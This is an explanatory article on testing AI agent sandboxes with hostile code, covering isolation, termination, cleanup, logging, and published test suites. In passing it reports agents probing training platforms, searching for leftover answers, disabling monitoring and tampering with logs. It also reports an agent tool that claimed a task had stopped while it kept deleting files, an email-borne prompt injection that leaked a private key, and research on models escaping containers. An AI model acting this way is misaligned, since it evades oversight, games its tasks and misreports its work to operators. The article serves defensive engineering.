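# Testing agent sandboxes with hostile code

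## What is an agent sandbox, and what should it do when code misbehaves?

An agent sandbox is an enclosed computing environment in which an AI agent's code runs. An agent here is an AI model that acts by issuing commands or code for other software to execute. It edits files, installs packages and runs tests, and uses the output to choose its next step. The sandbox limits what that code can reach, consume and change. The machine and operating system on which the sandbox runs are called the host. A program outside the sandbox, called the supervisor, starts, limits, stops and records the code. Large AI laboratories use sandboxes in large numbers. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trains and evaluates its models, where one unit of about 160 machines serves some 3 million sandboxes a day.

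An agent sandbox should isolate the code it runs, end programs that would run forever, remove the files they wrote, and record what they did. Isolation is most of what people buy, but it does not provide the other three. Engineers can test each duty by running code whose harmful behaviour they know in advance and checking the result from outside the sandbox.

### From a proposed command to a running process

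A language model only produces text. When an agent "runs a command", the model writes the name of a tool and some arguments, and ordinary software acts on them. In *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, when the model calls a tool, the software around it executes the matching shell command in a sandbox, captures the output, works out what changed in the files, and returns the output to the model. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluating models, works similarly. According to the institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, it sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in.

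Before proposed code runs, the supervisor can refuse the request or attach limits to it. The supervisor works with code blocks, each a piece of code that it passes to the sandbox to execute. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes & isolation*, a teaching overview, warns against treating a check on the request as a check on the program. Even if a request is well formed and the user is entitled to make it, the resulting program can still do things nobody authorised.

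Once the supervisor goes ahead, the operating system starts a process, which is a running program with its own private memory. A process can start child processes, which can start their own. On Linux a child normally inherits its parent's user identity and open files, so a one-line command can turn into dozens of processes with much the same access. Reading the command's text is not much help at this point. In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's AI Red Team points out that an application that inspects tool calls cannot see what a subprocess does after handing control to it. The team therefore wants the operating system to enforce the limits, because the operating system's rules cover every process, however it started.

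### Why the code counts as untrusted

The word "untrusted" describes the precautions taken with code rather than who wrote it. Much of what an agent runs does not come from the model. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists third-party scripts that agents fetch while working and plugins of unknown origin, alongside the commands that models generate.

Plain mistakes cause much of the reported damage. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) relays a developer's account of an agent that was clearing a test copy of a project. In the copy, 614 folders were links to the live files. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 files of real work in 103 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a smaller case, in which the professor had asked only for updated page numbers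 and later recovered the files from Dropbox. Both are users' own stories about agents working on their real files. DeepSeek's engineers saw the same kind of error inside sandboxes when an agent's ordinary text search over the entire file system hit a kernel bug and crashed the kernel.

Harm can also come from text planted for the agent to read, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. NVIDIA's team lists places where such instructions hide, including code repositories, proposed code changes, project histories and the configuration files that agents consult for guidance. A survey of incidents in the Japanese trade press, @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, includes an agent that read an email with hidden instructions and sent a private key to an outsider. Asking a person to approve each command is an unreliable defence. The same article reports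 an experiment in which Anthropic slipped one plainly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 testers, and only 143 of them stopped it.

The model itself can also make harmful choices. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training agents by reinforcement learning, describes agents that probed the platform instead of doing their task in 25 training environments. In one of these, a hacking exercise, it happened in 23 of 146 sessions. Some agents tried to interfere with the software that executed their commands, but this ended their own sessions, and the developers found no case in which an agent obtained credentials. Huang and colleagues also found agents searching platform files for leftover answers to their tasks. When UK AISI released its toolkit, it named accidental damage as the main current concern and attacks by misaligned models as a future one. The training reports suggest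 that accidental damage is still the greater concern, but by a smaller margin.

The cause of misbehavior hardly matters to the design of a sandbox. The operating system receives the same command to delete a folder whether it came from a typo, an email containing malicious instructions or a model taking a shortcut.

### What separates the code from the host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls files, memory, devices and the network, and programs use system calls to request access to them. The kinds of isolation differ mainly in which kernel receives those calls.

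An ordinary process has private memory, so it cannot write into another process's memory by accident. But it has little else of its own, since it calls the host kernel directly and can open any file its user can open.

A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) explain in *Firecracker* that Linux builds containers from several kernel features: control groups cap processor time and memory, namespaces give the group its own list of processes and network interfaces, and a filter called seccomp-bpf restricts the system calls it may make. The container still runs on the host's kernel. Tightening the filter helps, but it also breaks software, because a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 system calls to run without problems. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) calls for stronger isolation than a standard container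 for generated code, since one kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape.

An application kernel is a substitute kernel that sits between the sandboxed code and the host kernel. gVisor, an open-source example, reimplements much of Linux and handles the code's system calls itself. Its responses look like Linux's, but a command that prints the kernel log returns joke start-up messages that gVisor generates. gVisor still makes a limited set of its own calls to the host kernel, so the host kernel still matters. Its developers say it does not stop attacks that exploit the processor's side effects, or a fault at a higher level that starts the container without gVisor.

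A microVM is a small virtual machine that gives the code its own complete guest kernel. The processor's hardware and a program called a virtual machine monitor separate that guest from the host. Amazon's monitor, Firecracker, has about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, the general-purpose program it replaced, has more than 1.4 million. Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker starts application code in under 125 milliseconds. NVIDIA's team prefers full virtualisation to gVisor, and gVisor to a shared kernel. Operators also combine these methods. DeepSeek, for example, runs its containers inside virtual machines and reserves microVMs for security-sensitive work because they use more memory and start more slowly.

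### One code block from creation to destruction

Suppose a user asks an agent to total the sales figures in a spreadsheet, and the agent writes a short program to do it.

The supervisor first creates the environment by choosing a file-system image, making the spreadsheet available, and setting limits on processor, memory, lifetime and network access. In DeepSeek's example request, the caller asks for four processor cores and 4,096 megabytes of memory, and permits access to one public package library but not another. The Open Container Initiative's *Runtime and Lifecycle*, the industry standard for containers, requires the runtime (the software that makes the container) to build the configured environment in a separate step before the user's program starts. If the runtime cannot apply a setting, it must raise an error and create no container. This rule is sensible because a container created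 without its memory limit would seem to work normally until something used too much memory.

A sandbox must apply its limits before the agent's code runs. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), a launcher starts a new process with no outside network access. That process gives up the ability to gain further privileges, restricts its own writes to one working directory, and only then runs the code. A text filter has already rejected commands that match known patterns for mass deletion or for flooding the machine with processes, which could do damage even within the permitted directory. Such a filter catches only the patterns its developers anticipated, so it can only supplement the other limits.

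While the program runs, the supervisor collects its output and tracks its running time. In the same design, a watchdog in the parent process does both and ends the entire session when time runs out. The sales program usually just finishes, but if it hangs, the supervisor has to stop it. The container standard requires only that the "kill" operation send a signal to the container process. What happens to that process's children depends on how the runtime and kernel are set up.

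Next the supervisor collects the results, which are an exit code, the printed output and perhaps one file with the total. These also came from untrusted code. AI Engineer's overview recommends that a trusted component check the path, type and size of any file before saving it outside the sandbox.

Last, the supervisor destroys the environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the common pattern, in which the system creates a fresh container for each episode of an agent's work and destroys it when the episode ends. Many code blocks may run during an episode. At DeepSeek, the median container lasts 17.4 minutes, and edited files, installed packages and running services persist from one command to the next. The supervisor may therefore need to stop code many times before it destroys the sandbox.

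### Termination, cleanup and logging

Termination means stopping a code block and every process it started. Cleanup means destroying the files, memory, credentials and other state that a run leaves behind. Logging means recording what the code did and how the sandbox responded. Isolation alone does not provide termination, cleanup or logging.

An endless loop in a perfectly isolated microVM harms nothing outside it but keeps using processor time until something stops it. Stopping the visible program may leave its descendant processes running, and a message that the job has stopped is weak evidence that it has. CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026) relays one Windows user's account of an agent tool that reported a task as successfully stopped while it continued deleting files. No sandbox was involved, but a supervisor can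 make the same error. The container standard does not specify whether a runtime shows its errors to the user.

Strong isolation makes termination easier, since shutting down a microVM ends every process inside it at once, but termination doesn't necessarily remove the data those processes leave behind. When DeepSeek pauses a microVM, it saves the machine's memory to a snapshot before terminating the process that ran it, so that work can resume later. Deleting a container can also leave data behind. The standard forbids the runtime to delete resources that the container used but did not create, so anything the code wrote to a shared host folder stays there. NVIDIA's team warns that long-lived sandboxes accumulate cached credentials, old scripts and proprietary code, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* notes that a sandbox which persists across users becomes a channel between their sessions.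 The danger is greatest under warm reuse, where an operator runs a new job in a previously used sandbox without rebuilding it.

A sandbox can block a forbidden action without recording it. gVisor offers runtime monitoring as a feature separate from its isolation. Logging cannot safely depend on the code being monitored. *Airlock* (2026) cites audits that found some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. Logs also need size limits. One DeepSeek agent ran a command that prints the same line endlessly, and the platform saved the output until it filled tens of gigabytes of storage.

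### Positive and negative tests

A positive test checks that permitted work succeeds. Google's guide to Sandbox2, its tool for confining individual programs, recommends running the program as in production, with its normal arguments and input files, to see whether it completes without violating the sandbox's policy. The guide's claim that this test also makes sure the policy is correct is only partly true, because it finds a policy that forbids too much but would pass one that forbids nothing.

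A negative test checks that forbidden actions fail. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training software-engineering agents, describes one that runs every time a sandbox starts. The sandbox tries to connect to three addresses at which cloud providers serve a machine's private configuration data. Network policy should block all three, and if any of them responds, the run fails. Configuration alone was not a reliable safeguard because the model could see and unset some of the network settings. The test covers only these three addresses, so it does not check whether other destinations are blocked.

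A sandbox needs both positive and negative tests. A sandbox in which no program can start will pass every negative test, since nothing forbidden happens. AI Engineer's overview therefore pairs a permitted case with a prohibited one for each guarantee a sandbox provides. For a time limit, the pair might be a program that finishes early and returns its answer, and a program that never finishes on its own but is gone from the host soon after the deadline. The second case is a hostile test, which consists of a code block with a known harmful behaviour and the result a working sandbox should produce.

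## What does a test suite of hostile code contain?

A hostile test has five parts: a starting state, a harmful behaviour, an expected response, an observation from outside the sandbox, and a verdict. A test suite collects such tests so that engineers can rerun them whenever the sandbox changes. The practice developed around programming contests, and AI researchers have since published suites of their own. The researchers' suites mostly test what code can reach from inside a sandbox. Far fewer of their tests check whether the sandbox stops the code, cleans up after it or records what it did.

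### The parts of a hostile test

For example, a test of a ten-second time limit starts with a newly built sandbox, with the limit switched on, and a list of the processes already running on the host. Without that list, a tester who finds a stray process afterwards cannot tell whether the test left it there.

The behaviour is what the code block does. To test a time limit, Tochev and Bogdanov (2010), in *Validating the Security and Stability of the Grader for a Programming Contest System*, used a program that prints the right answer and then loops forever. The grader should reject such a program even though its answer is correct. They also warn that a runaway program is harder to write than it looks. If the loop only counts to a very large number, the compiler may work out the result in advance, and the program finishes at once. A tester who missed this would conclude that the sandbox could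 handle an endless loop without having tested one.

The tester has to specify the expected response before the run, in enough detail that the sandbox could fail to produce it. "The sandbox handles the timeout" is too vague. A better version is that two seconds after the deadline, no process from the code block remains on the host, and the supervisor's record gives the time limit as the reason the code was stopped. Limits also need tests just above and just below them. Tochev and Bogdanov's memory tests include one program that uses slightly more than the limit and another that uses slightly less. Almost any limit would stop a program that asked for a thousand times too much memory, so that test would not reveal a limit set to the wrong value.

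The tester makes the outside observation by reading the host's process list again after the deadline. Output from inside the sandbox is poor evidence because the code under test may have tampered with it. Forišek's *Security of Programming Contest Systems* describes a contest entry that solved nothing but interfered with the tool that compared its output with the correct answer. The system accepted the entry and looked normal afterwards. *sandbox-probe*, a modern tool from the security firm ControlPlane, has a similar weakness. It runs inside a sandbox, often started by an agent at the user's request, and reports which resources it can reach. An agent could rewrite that report before the user reads it, and ControlPlane acknowledges that the tool does not yet guard against this.

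The verdict records whether the observation matches the expected response. Besides pass and fail, it needs a third value for runs in which the hostile code stops before it tests the control. Suppose the sandbox lacks a library that the runaway program needs, so the program crashes on its first line. It leaves no stray process on the host, so a suite with only two verdicts would record a false pass, meaning that the test reports success although the control did nothing.

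### Programming contests had the problem first

In many programming contests, students submit source code to a program called a judge or grader, which compiles it, runs it in a sandbox on hidden inputs and marks the output. The organisers are running code from strangers, some of whom have a reason to cheat because prizes and university places can depend on the result.

In 2006 Forišek listed ten kinds of attack on these systems, after trying almost all of them on test installations. Several concern termination. A judge that times only the process it started will miss work done by that process's children. A program can also wait for something that never arrives. Waiting uses no processor time, so a limit on processor time never stops the program, and Forišek recommends adding a longer limit on elapsed time.

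In one attack that relies on poor cleanup between runs, a program saves the results of a long calculation in a temporary file and reads them in later runs to save time. This damages nothing, but the later runs no longer start from the state the organisers intended. Forišek discusses logs only briefly, as files that contestants must not read and as a way to monitor contestants, and describes no attack on the logs themselves.

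Honest contestants caused some of the trouble. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main contest for secondary-school students, limited compilation time after a legitimate program took about 90 seconds to compile.

Tochev and Bogdanov built a suite to check the judge for the 2009 IOI. They started with ordinary programs for simple tasks, such as adding two numbers. A correct solution in each programming language showed that the compilers and the rest of the system worked, and wrong or crashing solutions showed that the judge could distinguish between types of failure. They then added hostile entries, including oversized source files and programs that tried to read the judge's own files, open network connections, start extra processes or flood the output. Another test used a faulty checker, the program that marks the output, which hung on purpose to show whether the judge recovered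 and alerted the organisers.

The right response to a forbidden action was not always obvious. Many contestants forgot to remove a debugging line that opened a file on their own computer, so immediate disqualification would have punished honest mistakes. A standard sorting function also sometimes read a system file that the sandbox's designers had not expected it to need. Tochev and Bogdanov reran the suite as they set up a series of competitions with different operating systems, hardware and marking rules. They found several issues this way but do not list them.

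*A New Contest Sandbox* (Mareš and Blackham, 2012) describes a sandbox built from namespaces and control groups, the Linux features that containers use. Earlier contest sandboxes typically paused a program at every system call to inspect it, which was slow and worked badly for programs with several processes. In the paper's benchmark, a program that made a million system calls took 9.26 seconds under the old method and 3.56 seconds under the new one, the same as with no sandbox. Mareš and Blackham published a test suite with the code and checked that the sandbox withstood every attack they knew of. They could not prove that their list of risks was complete, since that would require proving the whole Linux kernel correct. The sandbox is now a separate project that several contest systems run, according to *isolate* (Mareš and Blackham).

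Agent developers can reuse much of this, but not the rules about what to forbid. A contest entry has one small job and doesn't need the network, so a judge can ban child processes. Coding agents start them all the time, for example to run tests or a local web server. An agent sandbox therefore has to permit child processes and then stop every one of them, which is harder to do and to test.

### SandboxEval

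*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025), from the UL Research Institutes' Digital Safety Research Institute, is a test suite for people who evaluate language models by running the code those models produce. The team had noticed that some researchers run such code on their own laptops with few or no protections, and that others may not know how their test environment is configured.

The suite consists of 51 hand-written Python tests for Linux systems:

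- Nineteen tests look for exposed information. They cover the machine's hardware, users, running processes and environment variables, the contents of its directories, and the ownership and permissions of files.
- Seventeen tests try to manipulate the filesystem, for example by creating, moving, deleting, reading, changing or executing files, or by altering who owns them and who may use them.
- Eight tests attempt outside communication, including web requests, remote logins, email, text messages and cloud storage.
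- Seven tests cover dangerous operations: occupying the processor, congesting the network, filling the disk, gaining administrator access, corrupting system files, opening critical files to everyone and shutting the machine down.

Rabin and colleagues ran the suite on Dyff, their institute's open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff uses Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. Each piece of untrusted code gets its own container, runs as an ordinary user and makes its system calls to gVisor. A network policy blocks all traffic except to a few internal addresses that Kubernetes needs. Each job has resource limits and a timeout, and any data it receives is a read-only copy. Dyff is carefully configured, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the suite would perform on a badly built sandbox.

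Each test ends in one of three verdicts. "Accessed" means the code ran and returned the intended outcome. "Denied" means it did not return that outcome, or it got a permission error. "Unknown" means the testers could not determine what happened.

On Dyff, every test of outside communication and every dangerous operation returned Denied. Most of the information tests returned Accessed, including seven of the ten about the system itself. However, Rabin and colleagues found that most of this information concerned only the container, and programs need some of it for basic work. They included such tests so that operators could decide item by item what information code needs.

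The most useful finding was that untrusted code on Dyff could see environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts) containing keys, internet addresses and cryptographic hashes. This prompted a review of whether the container needed those variables. None of the protective measures that Rabin and colleagues list for Dyff deals with environment variables, so an engineer who only read the list could easily have missed the problem.

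The suite also found 5,901 writable files, all in either the directory where Linux presents information about running processes or the one for temporary files. The team checked that code could not reach the host through either directory.

Rabin and colleagues also ran tests directly on a research laptop, where all the attempts at outside communication succeeded, as did the shutdown tests. A test counts as "denied" whenever it does not return the expected outcome, so a broken test would also be marked "denied". The laptop results make the Dyff results more convincing by showing that the communication tests can work. However, a test could still have failed on Dyff because its container lacked a library that was present on the laptop.

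#### Real actions and stand-ins

Rabin and colleagues assumed that Dyff might be badly misconfigured. They ran the information tests as written because these only read data. For the filesystem tests, they checked permissions instead of changing anything, and inferred that hostile code could alter any file the user had permission to write to.

Rabin and colleagues used harmless stand-ins for outside communication and dangerous operations. For example, they tested whether code could write random bytes to a directory instead of having it fill the disk. They acknowledge that a stand-in indicates a risk but cannot guarantee what the real action would do. Their caution made sense on a platform in active use, but on a disposable machine a tester can often perform the real action safely.

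Several of the "Denied" verdicts are therefore inferences. The verdict on occupying resources is the weakest for testing termination. Dyff lets users run processor-heavy jobs for long periods, and the verdict is based on each container having a resource limit. The test didn't require Dyff to kill a runaway process, so the result doesn't show how quickly Dyff's timeout acts or whether it reaches child processes.

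#### Cleanup and logging

None of SandboxEval's 51 tests checks whether the supervisor cleans up after a job. One tries to delete a file, but that only shows whether hostile code can delete things. A cleanup test needs two jobs, one to plant a canary (a unique, harmless marker) and a later one to look for it. SandboxEval found that code on Dyff could write to the temporary directory, which would be an obvious place to plant the canary.

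The omission is surprising because Rabin and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues that found this kind of failure in OpenAI's code sandbox. The sandbox did not isolate files between sessions, so one session could read files that a user had uploaded in another.

The tests also don't check whether logs are complete. The verdicts depend on what the code managed to do, not on what Dyff recorded about it, so a platform that blocked every attempt would get the same results even if it logged none of them.

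#### Letting a language model write the tests

Rabin and colleagues also tried to generate the suite automatically, using three versions of Code Llama, a coding model from 2023. They asked each version for ten programs per scenario. On average, only 16.47% of the output was syntactically valid Python, partly because the models mixed explanations into the code. Removing the explanations raised the figure to 40.13%.

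The models, including the version trained for safer deployment, produced at least one valid program for every malicious scenario. Most of the valid programs could not run without changes because they lacked imports or used dummy arguments. Many also did not report their outcome in a form the testers could inspect, so the team went back to its hand-written tests.

Newer models would surely write better Python. Inspecting the outcome is a harder problem to fix, because a generated program supplies only the hostile behaviour for a test. Someone still has to set the starting state, define the expected response and observe the result from outside the sandbox.

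### Scoring sandboxes with the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy

SandboxEval lists results for one system, which makes two sandboxes hard to compare. In the blog post *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, georgebuilds says the word "sandboxed" doesn't help much either, because one team uses it for a container, another for a microVM and a third for a read-only folder. The post introduces a scoring scheme meant to be more precise.

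The scheme itself, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* (2026), divides a sandbox's defences into seven layers:

1. compute isolation
2. resource limits
3. the filesystem boundary
4. the network boundary
5. the handling of credentials
6. action governance, meaning rules about what an agent may do with access it already has
7. observability, which includes logging

It also lists seven threats: data theft, supply-chain compromise, destructive operations, movement into other systems, persistence, privilege escalation and denial of service.

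Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. A 0 means no enforcement. A 1 means the sandboxed program can get around the control, for example by ignoring a setting meant to send its traffic through a filter. A 2 means separate software enforces the control but an operator can reconfigure it. A 3 means the kernel enforces it and nobody can weaken it during the session. A 4 means the boundary is structural. For example, a sandbox with no network device scores 4 for its network boundary. A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the operator can adjust the control.

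Fixed rules turn these scores into ratings for each threat. The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if the filesystem, network and credential layers all have a strength of at least 2. E2B, a cloud sandbox that uses Firecracker microVMs, scores 4, 2 and 1 on those layers. Its credential score is low because the agent can read secrets from environment variables. E2B therefore gets only a partial rating for data theft, even though its compute isolation has the top score. This is useful because a buyer impressed by the microVM might overlook how the sandbox handles credentials.

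Users of the taxonomy can also score a combination of products by taking the higher score at each layer. Adding a policy tool called Warden raises E2B's credential score to 2, and the combination then counts as addressing data theft. But this result is only a calculation. The two products might interfere with each other, or some traffic might bypass Warden, so the taxonomy recommends testing the combined system.

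#### How much testing lies behind the scores?

The taxonomy ranks four kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest: hands-on testing, source code, official documentation, and inference from indirect sources. It covers 26 products, but few of the scores come from testing, and at present they mostly reflect what vendors say about their products. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* (2026), an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, notes that nearly all the entries are inferences from documentation.

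A program called ast-probe is meant to improve on this. An engineer runs it inside a sandbox, where it tests the seven layers and produces a score card. It avoids doing damage by checking permissions. For example, it opens a file for writing and closes it without writing anything. It looks at the names and lengths of environment variables but does not log their values.

These precautions limit what the probe can detect. It cannot recognise security policies that let a program open a file but refuse the write. It also misclassifies some virtual machines as bare processes and gives them an isolation score of 0.

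Its biggest weakness is in logging. The probe can detect only monitoring that is visible from inside the sandbox, so it misses logs kept on the host or by a cloud provider, which hostile code has the least chance of altering. The taxonomy still advises users to prefer the probe's scores to scores based on documentation. For logging this seems to be a mistake, since good documentation of a host-based log is better evidence than a probe that cannot detect the log.

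The taxonomy covers the three duties unevenly. A session that ends automatically after a time limit earns a 2 for resource limits, even if nobody checks that its processes have stopped. The persistence threat covers processes and side effects that outlive the sandbox, such as scheduled tasks, but excludes user data kept on storage volumes, so it seems to exclude one customer's file turning up in another customer's session. The logging score rises with the detail of the record and is highest for full telemetry or a tamper-evident log. According to TechRadar, the score does not measure how quickly an alert reaches a person, and no layer covers responses to failed containment, such as a kill switch.

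### Tests of ordinary function and tests of models

Some test suites with "sandbox" in their name contain no hostile code. LangChain's *SandboxProviderIntegrationTests* is a standard set of checks for companies that want their sandboxes to work with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. The checks create a sandbox, run a basic command, upload and download files, reconnect to an existing sandbox and delete it.

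These are all positive tests. The closest they come to testing cleanup is checking that the provider's list of sandboxes is empty again after a deletion. The provider supplies that list, so the check would still pass if the provider removed the entry but kept the files.

Other benchmarks use harmful code to test the model or agent rather than the sandbox. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes RedCode, which uses more than 4,000 test cases to find out whether agents will run or write risky code. RedCode's developers tested 19 models and found that agents refused risky operating-system actions more readily than code with subtle bugs. Another benchmark, CIRCLE, focuses on attacks that exhaust resources such as memory or processor time.

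In *CIBER*, Ba, Li and Li (2026) tested six models in two code-running agents, attacking through the user's request, tool output, the conversation history and the system prompt. They argue that an agent's reply is unreliable evidence of what it did, because an agent can refuse in its reply and still have run the code. They therefore ran each agent in a container with real privileges, inspected the environment afterwards, and classified the result as safe, an attempt or a success. Attacks that described the malicious code in words succeeded in 62.5% of cases, compared with 48.4% for attacks that supplied the code.

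CIBER's inspection afterwards is worth copying in sandbox tests, but its scores don't measure how well a sandbox contains hostile code. A "success" means that the agent carried out the harmful act, even if the sandbox fully contained it. If the agent refuses, no hostile code reaches the sandbox, so a useless sandbox can look safe. A sandbox test should therefore leave out the model and pass the code block directly to the supervisor.

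### What a fuller suite would cover

No common suite exists for comparing sandboxes. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of code execution by agents and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs and permission schemes on a shared benchmark.

The table below lists behaviours that a suite should include for termination, cleanup and logging. It compares the contest suite of Tochev and Bogdanov, SandboxEval, the taxonomy's probe and LangChain's checks. It omits Mareš and Blackham's suite because their paper does not list the individual tests. "Stand-in" means that the testers inferred the result from a harmless action. "Block only" means that the suite tests whether the sandbox prevents the action but not whether it records the attempt.

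| Duty | Behaviour | Expected response | Tochev and Bogdanov | Rabin and colleagues | AST probe | LangChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | Code prints a correct answer, then loops forever | The host has no process from it shortly after the deadline | Yes, but from the judge's verdict | Stand-in | No | No |
| Termination | Code waits forever without using the processor | A limit on real elapsed time ends it | Deadlocks only | No | No | No |
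| Termination | Code starts a child process and exits | The child process ends too | Only a ban on child processes | No | No | No |
| Termination | Code tries to exceed its share of memory, disk space or processes | It stops at the limit and the host stays responsive | Memory and processes | Stand-in | Looks for limits | No |
| Cleanup | Code leaves a canary in a temporary file | The next job cannot find it | No | No | No | No |
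| Cleanup | Code leaves a canary credential in memory or the environment | The next job cannot find it | No | Lists variables in one job | Scans variables in one job | No |
| Cleanup | Code schedules a task for after the job | The task never runs | No | No | Checks whether some system paths are writable | No |
| Cleanup | Code writes files, then the operator deletes the sandbox | The host holds none of the files | No | No | No | Provider's list only |
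| Logging | Code attempts a forbidden network connection | The log shows the attempt and the refusal | Block only | Block only | Block only | No |
| Logging | Code prints without end | Output stops at a size limit and the log notes the cut | Output flood only | No | No | No |
| Logging | Code tries to alter or disable the log | Earlier entries survive and the log shows the attempt | No | No | No | No |
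| Logging | A trusted component hangs | The operator receives a report | Yes, with a faulty checker | No | No | No |

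## How can hostile code be run without doing harm?

A tester can check whether a sandbox stops code from filling the disk by letting the code try, but the disk will fill up if the control doesn't work. A harmless stand-in avoids that risk but may never reach the control, as a real attempt would.

Antivirus testers faced this problem decades ago. *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, from the European antivirus research institute EICAR, compares testing with live viruses to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. EICAR's solution was a harmless 68-character program that antivirus makers agreed to detect as if it were a virus. However, *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), from the industry standards body AMTSO, warns that detecting the file shows only that a scanner is installed and running, not that it would catch a real virus.

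Sandbox testers can't test resource limits with a stand-in, because no kernel treats a small file as a full disk. A disk limit reacts to the space in use, so the test has to use some space.

Testers can sometimes run a real attack against a worthless target. In *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026), the software company Red Hat used a known kernel flaw to try to alter a file that several containers shared. The file held a single word that nobody needed. A test that fills the disk has no such harmless target, so the tester has to limit how far the damage can spread.

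### A disposable machine around the sandbox

The tester can put the whole sandbox inside another, disposable machine. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, which measures whether AI models can break out of containers. They ran each container inside a virtual machine and placed a file on that virtual machine, outside the container. A model that escaped the container could prove it by reading the file, but was still isolated from the system running the benchmark.

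A second container would be a poor outer layer because both containers would depend on the same kernel. In Red Hat's test with ordinary containers, a fresh container on the same machine showed the word as the attack had altered it. When the attack ran inside a virtual machine, the fresh container still showed the original word. A microVM sandbox needs either a spare physical computer or an outer machine that can run one virtual machine inside another.

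*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that a test environment must be more secure than its target, because an agent may find the environment easier to break. Marchand and colleagues had this problem during development, when models found four unintended routes to the file, some through default login details on the virtual machine. The team had to close each one. A fixed hostile test won't search for other routes as a model does, but leftover logins should still be removed from the outer machine.

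The machine also has to be disposable in practice. In *Malware analysis on AWS*, Amazon's cloud business recommends a separate account, a network with no route out, and machines that a script destroys after one session. Without such rules, it warns, people may keep test accounts for years or start using them for production.

### Fake secrets, and somewhere to send them

A hostile test that succeeds exposes whatever data it reaches. In another of Red Hat's tests, code read its process's environment variables and sent them to a server. When nothing blocked the request, the server logged all of them. If the variables had included real keys, the test would have leaked them into that log.

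In *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, CrowdStrike therefore keeps live secrets out of its test environments. When an agent needs credentials, CrowdStrike supplies test-only or canary ones that it can revoke immediately. They should have the same format as real ones and sit in the same places, because a control that recognises secrets by their pattern would not detect an obvious fake. The same goes for customer records and other data.

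The hostile code also needs somewhere to send the data. Disconnecting the network is the safest choice, but then every connection fails whether or not the sandbox's network policy works. Red Hat instead ran a local server that logged each request it received. The data reached the server when the code ran in a virtual machine with unfiltered traffic, but not when it ran under OpenShell, a sandbox that checks each destination against a policy. The virtual machine run served as a control, like SandboxEval's laptop runs. It showed that the code could send the data, which makes it believable that OpenShell blocked it.

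Testing with a local server can give misleading results if the policy treats internal and external addresses differently. For example, a sandbox might allow traffic to its neighbours and block the internet, so data could reach a neighbouring server but not an external one. The tester should give the server an address that the policy counts as external, while keeping it inside the isolated network.

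### Limits in the payload and a switch outside it

The payload, the part of a hostile test that does the harm, should have built-in limits. For example, Harness' *EC2 IO stress*, a ready-made test of how software copes with a busy disk, runs for a set time and either writes a set number of bytes or fills a set percentage of the disk.

The payload's own limit needs to be above the sandbox's limit but below what the outer machine can absorb. A payload that stops before reaching the sandbox's limit never triggers the control, so the tester may record a false pass, and a limit above what the outer machine can absorb protects nothing. A test of a ten-second deadline might use a program that exits after sixty seconds, which leaves the supervisor plenty of time to act first.

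A payload's limit is code and can have bugs, so the tester also needs a shut-off outside both the sandbox and the outer machine. AWS offers something similar in its Fault Injection Service, which deliberately causes faults in customers' systems. Alarms can stop an experiment automatically, and AWS (2024) added a "safety lever" that stops every running experiment in an account and region and blocks new ones. The block matters because an automated suite might otherwise go straight on to its next test. AWS documents an "engaging" state, after the lever is pulled, in which some experiments may still be running, so the operator should wait for confirmation.

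When testing hostile code, the shut-off should cut the outer machine's power from outside, without relying on that machine's operating system. A shut-off program installed on the virtual machine could freeze along with it. When Marchand and colleagues gave newer models much longer runs, some attacks crashed the container, and others, usually attacks on the kernel, left the whole virtual machine unresponsive. One or the other happened in all 14 failed attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

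### Mild tests first

Rabin and colleagues ran SandboxEval's read-only tests first and its stand-ins for dangerous operations last. On a disposable machine, testers can then move on to real operations, starting with a small write, followed by a connection to the local server, a bounded attempt to exhaust a resource, and finally an attack on the isolation.

The early results show whether the later tests are safe to run. If a harmless connection test reaches the real internet, the outer network is open, and the tester should fix that before running anything that sends data.

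When tests run in sequence, one can contaminate the next. Red Hat cleared the machine's cached file data between attacks because the altered word from one attack could otherwise have appeared in the result of another. Rebuilding the outer machine each time is slower but more thorough.

### Example: filling a disk

Suppose a sandbox has a 1 GB disk quota. The tester builds a disposable virtual machine that keeps its own system files on one disk and gives the sandbox a separate, nearly empty 5 GB disk. The payload writes random data, because some storage systems would compress repetitive data to take up less space. It stops at 2 GB, keeps the file for five minutes and exits. Meanwhile, the outer machine measures the space in use on the 5 GB disk.

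If the quota holds, writing fails at about 1 GB and roughly 4 GB stays free. A second run that writes only 900 MB should succeed, which rules out a quota that is far too strict.

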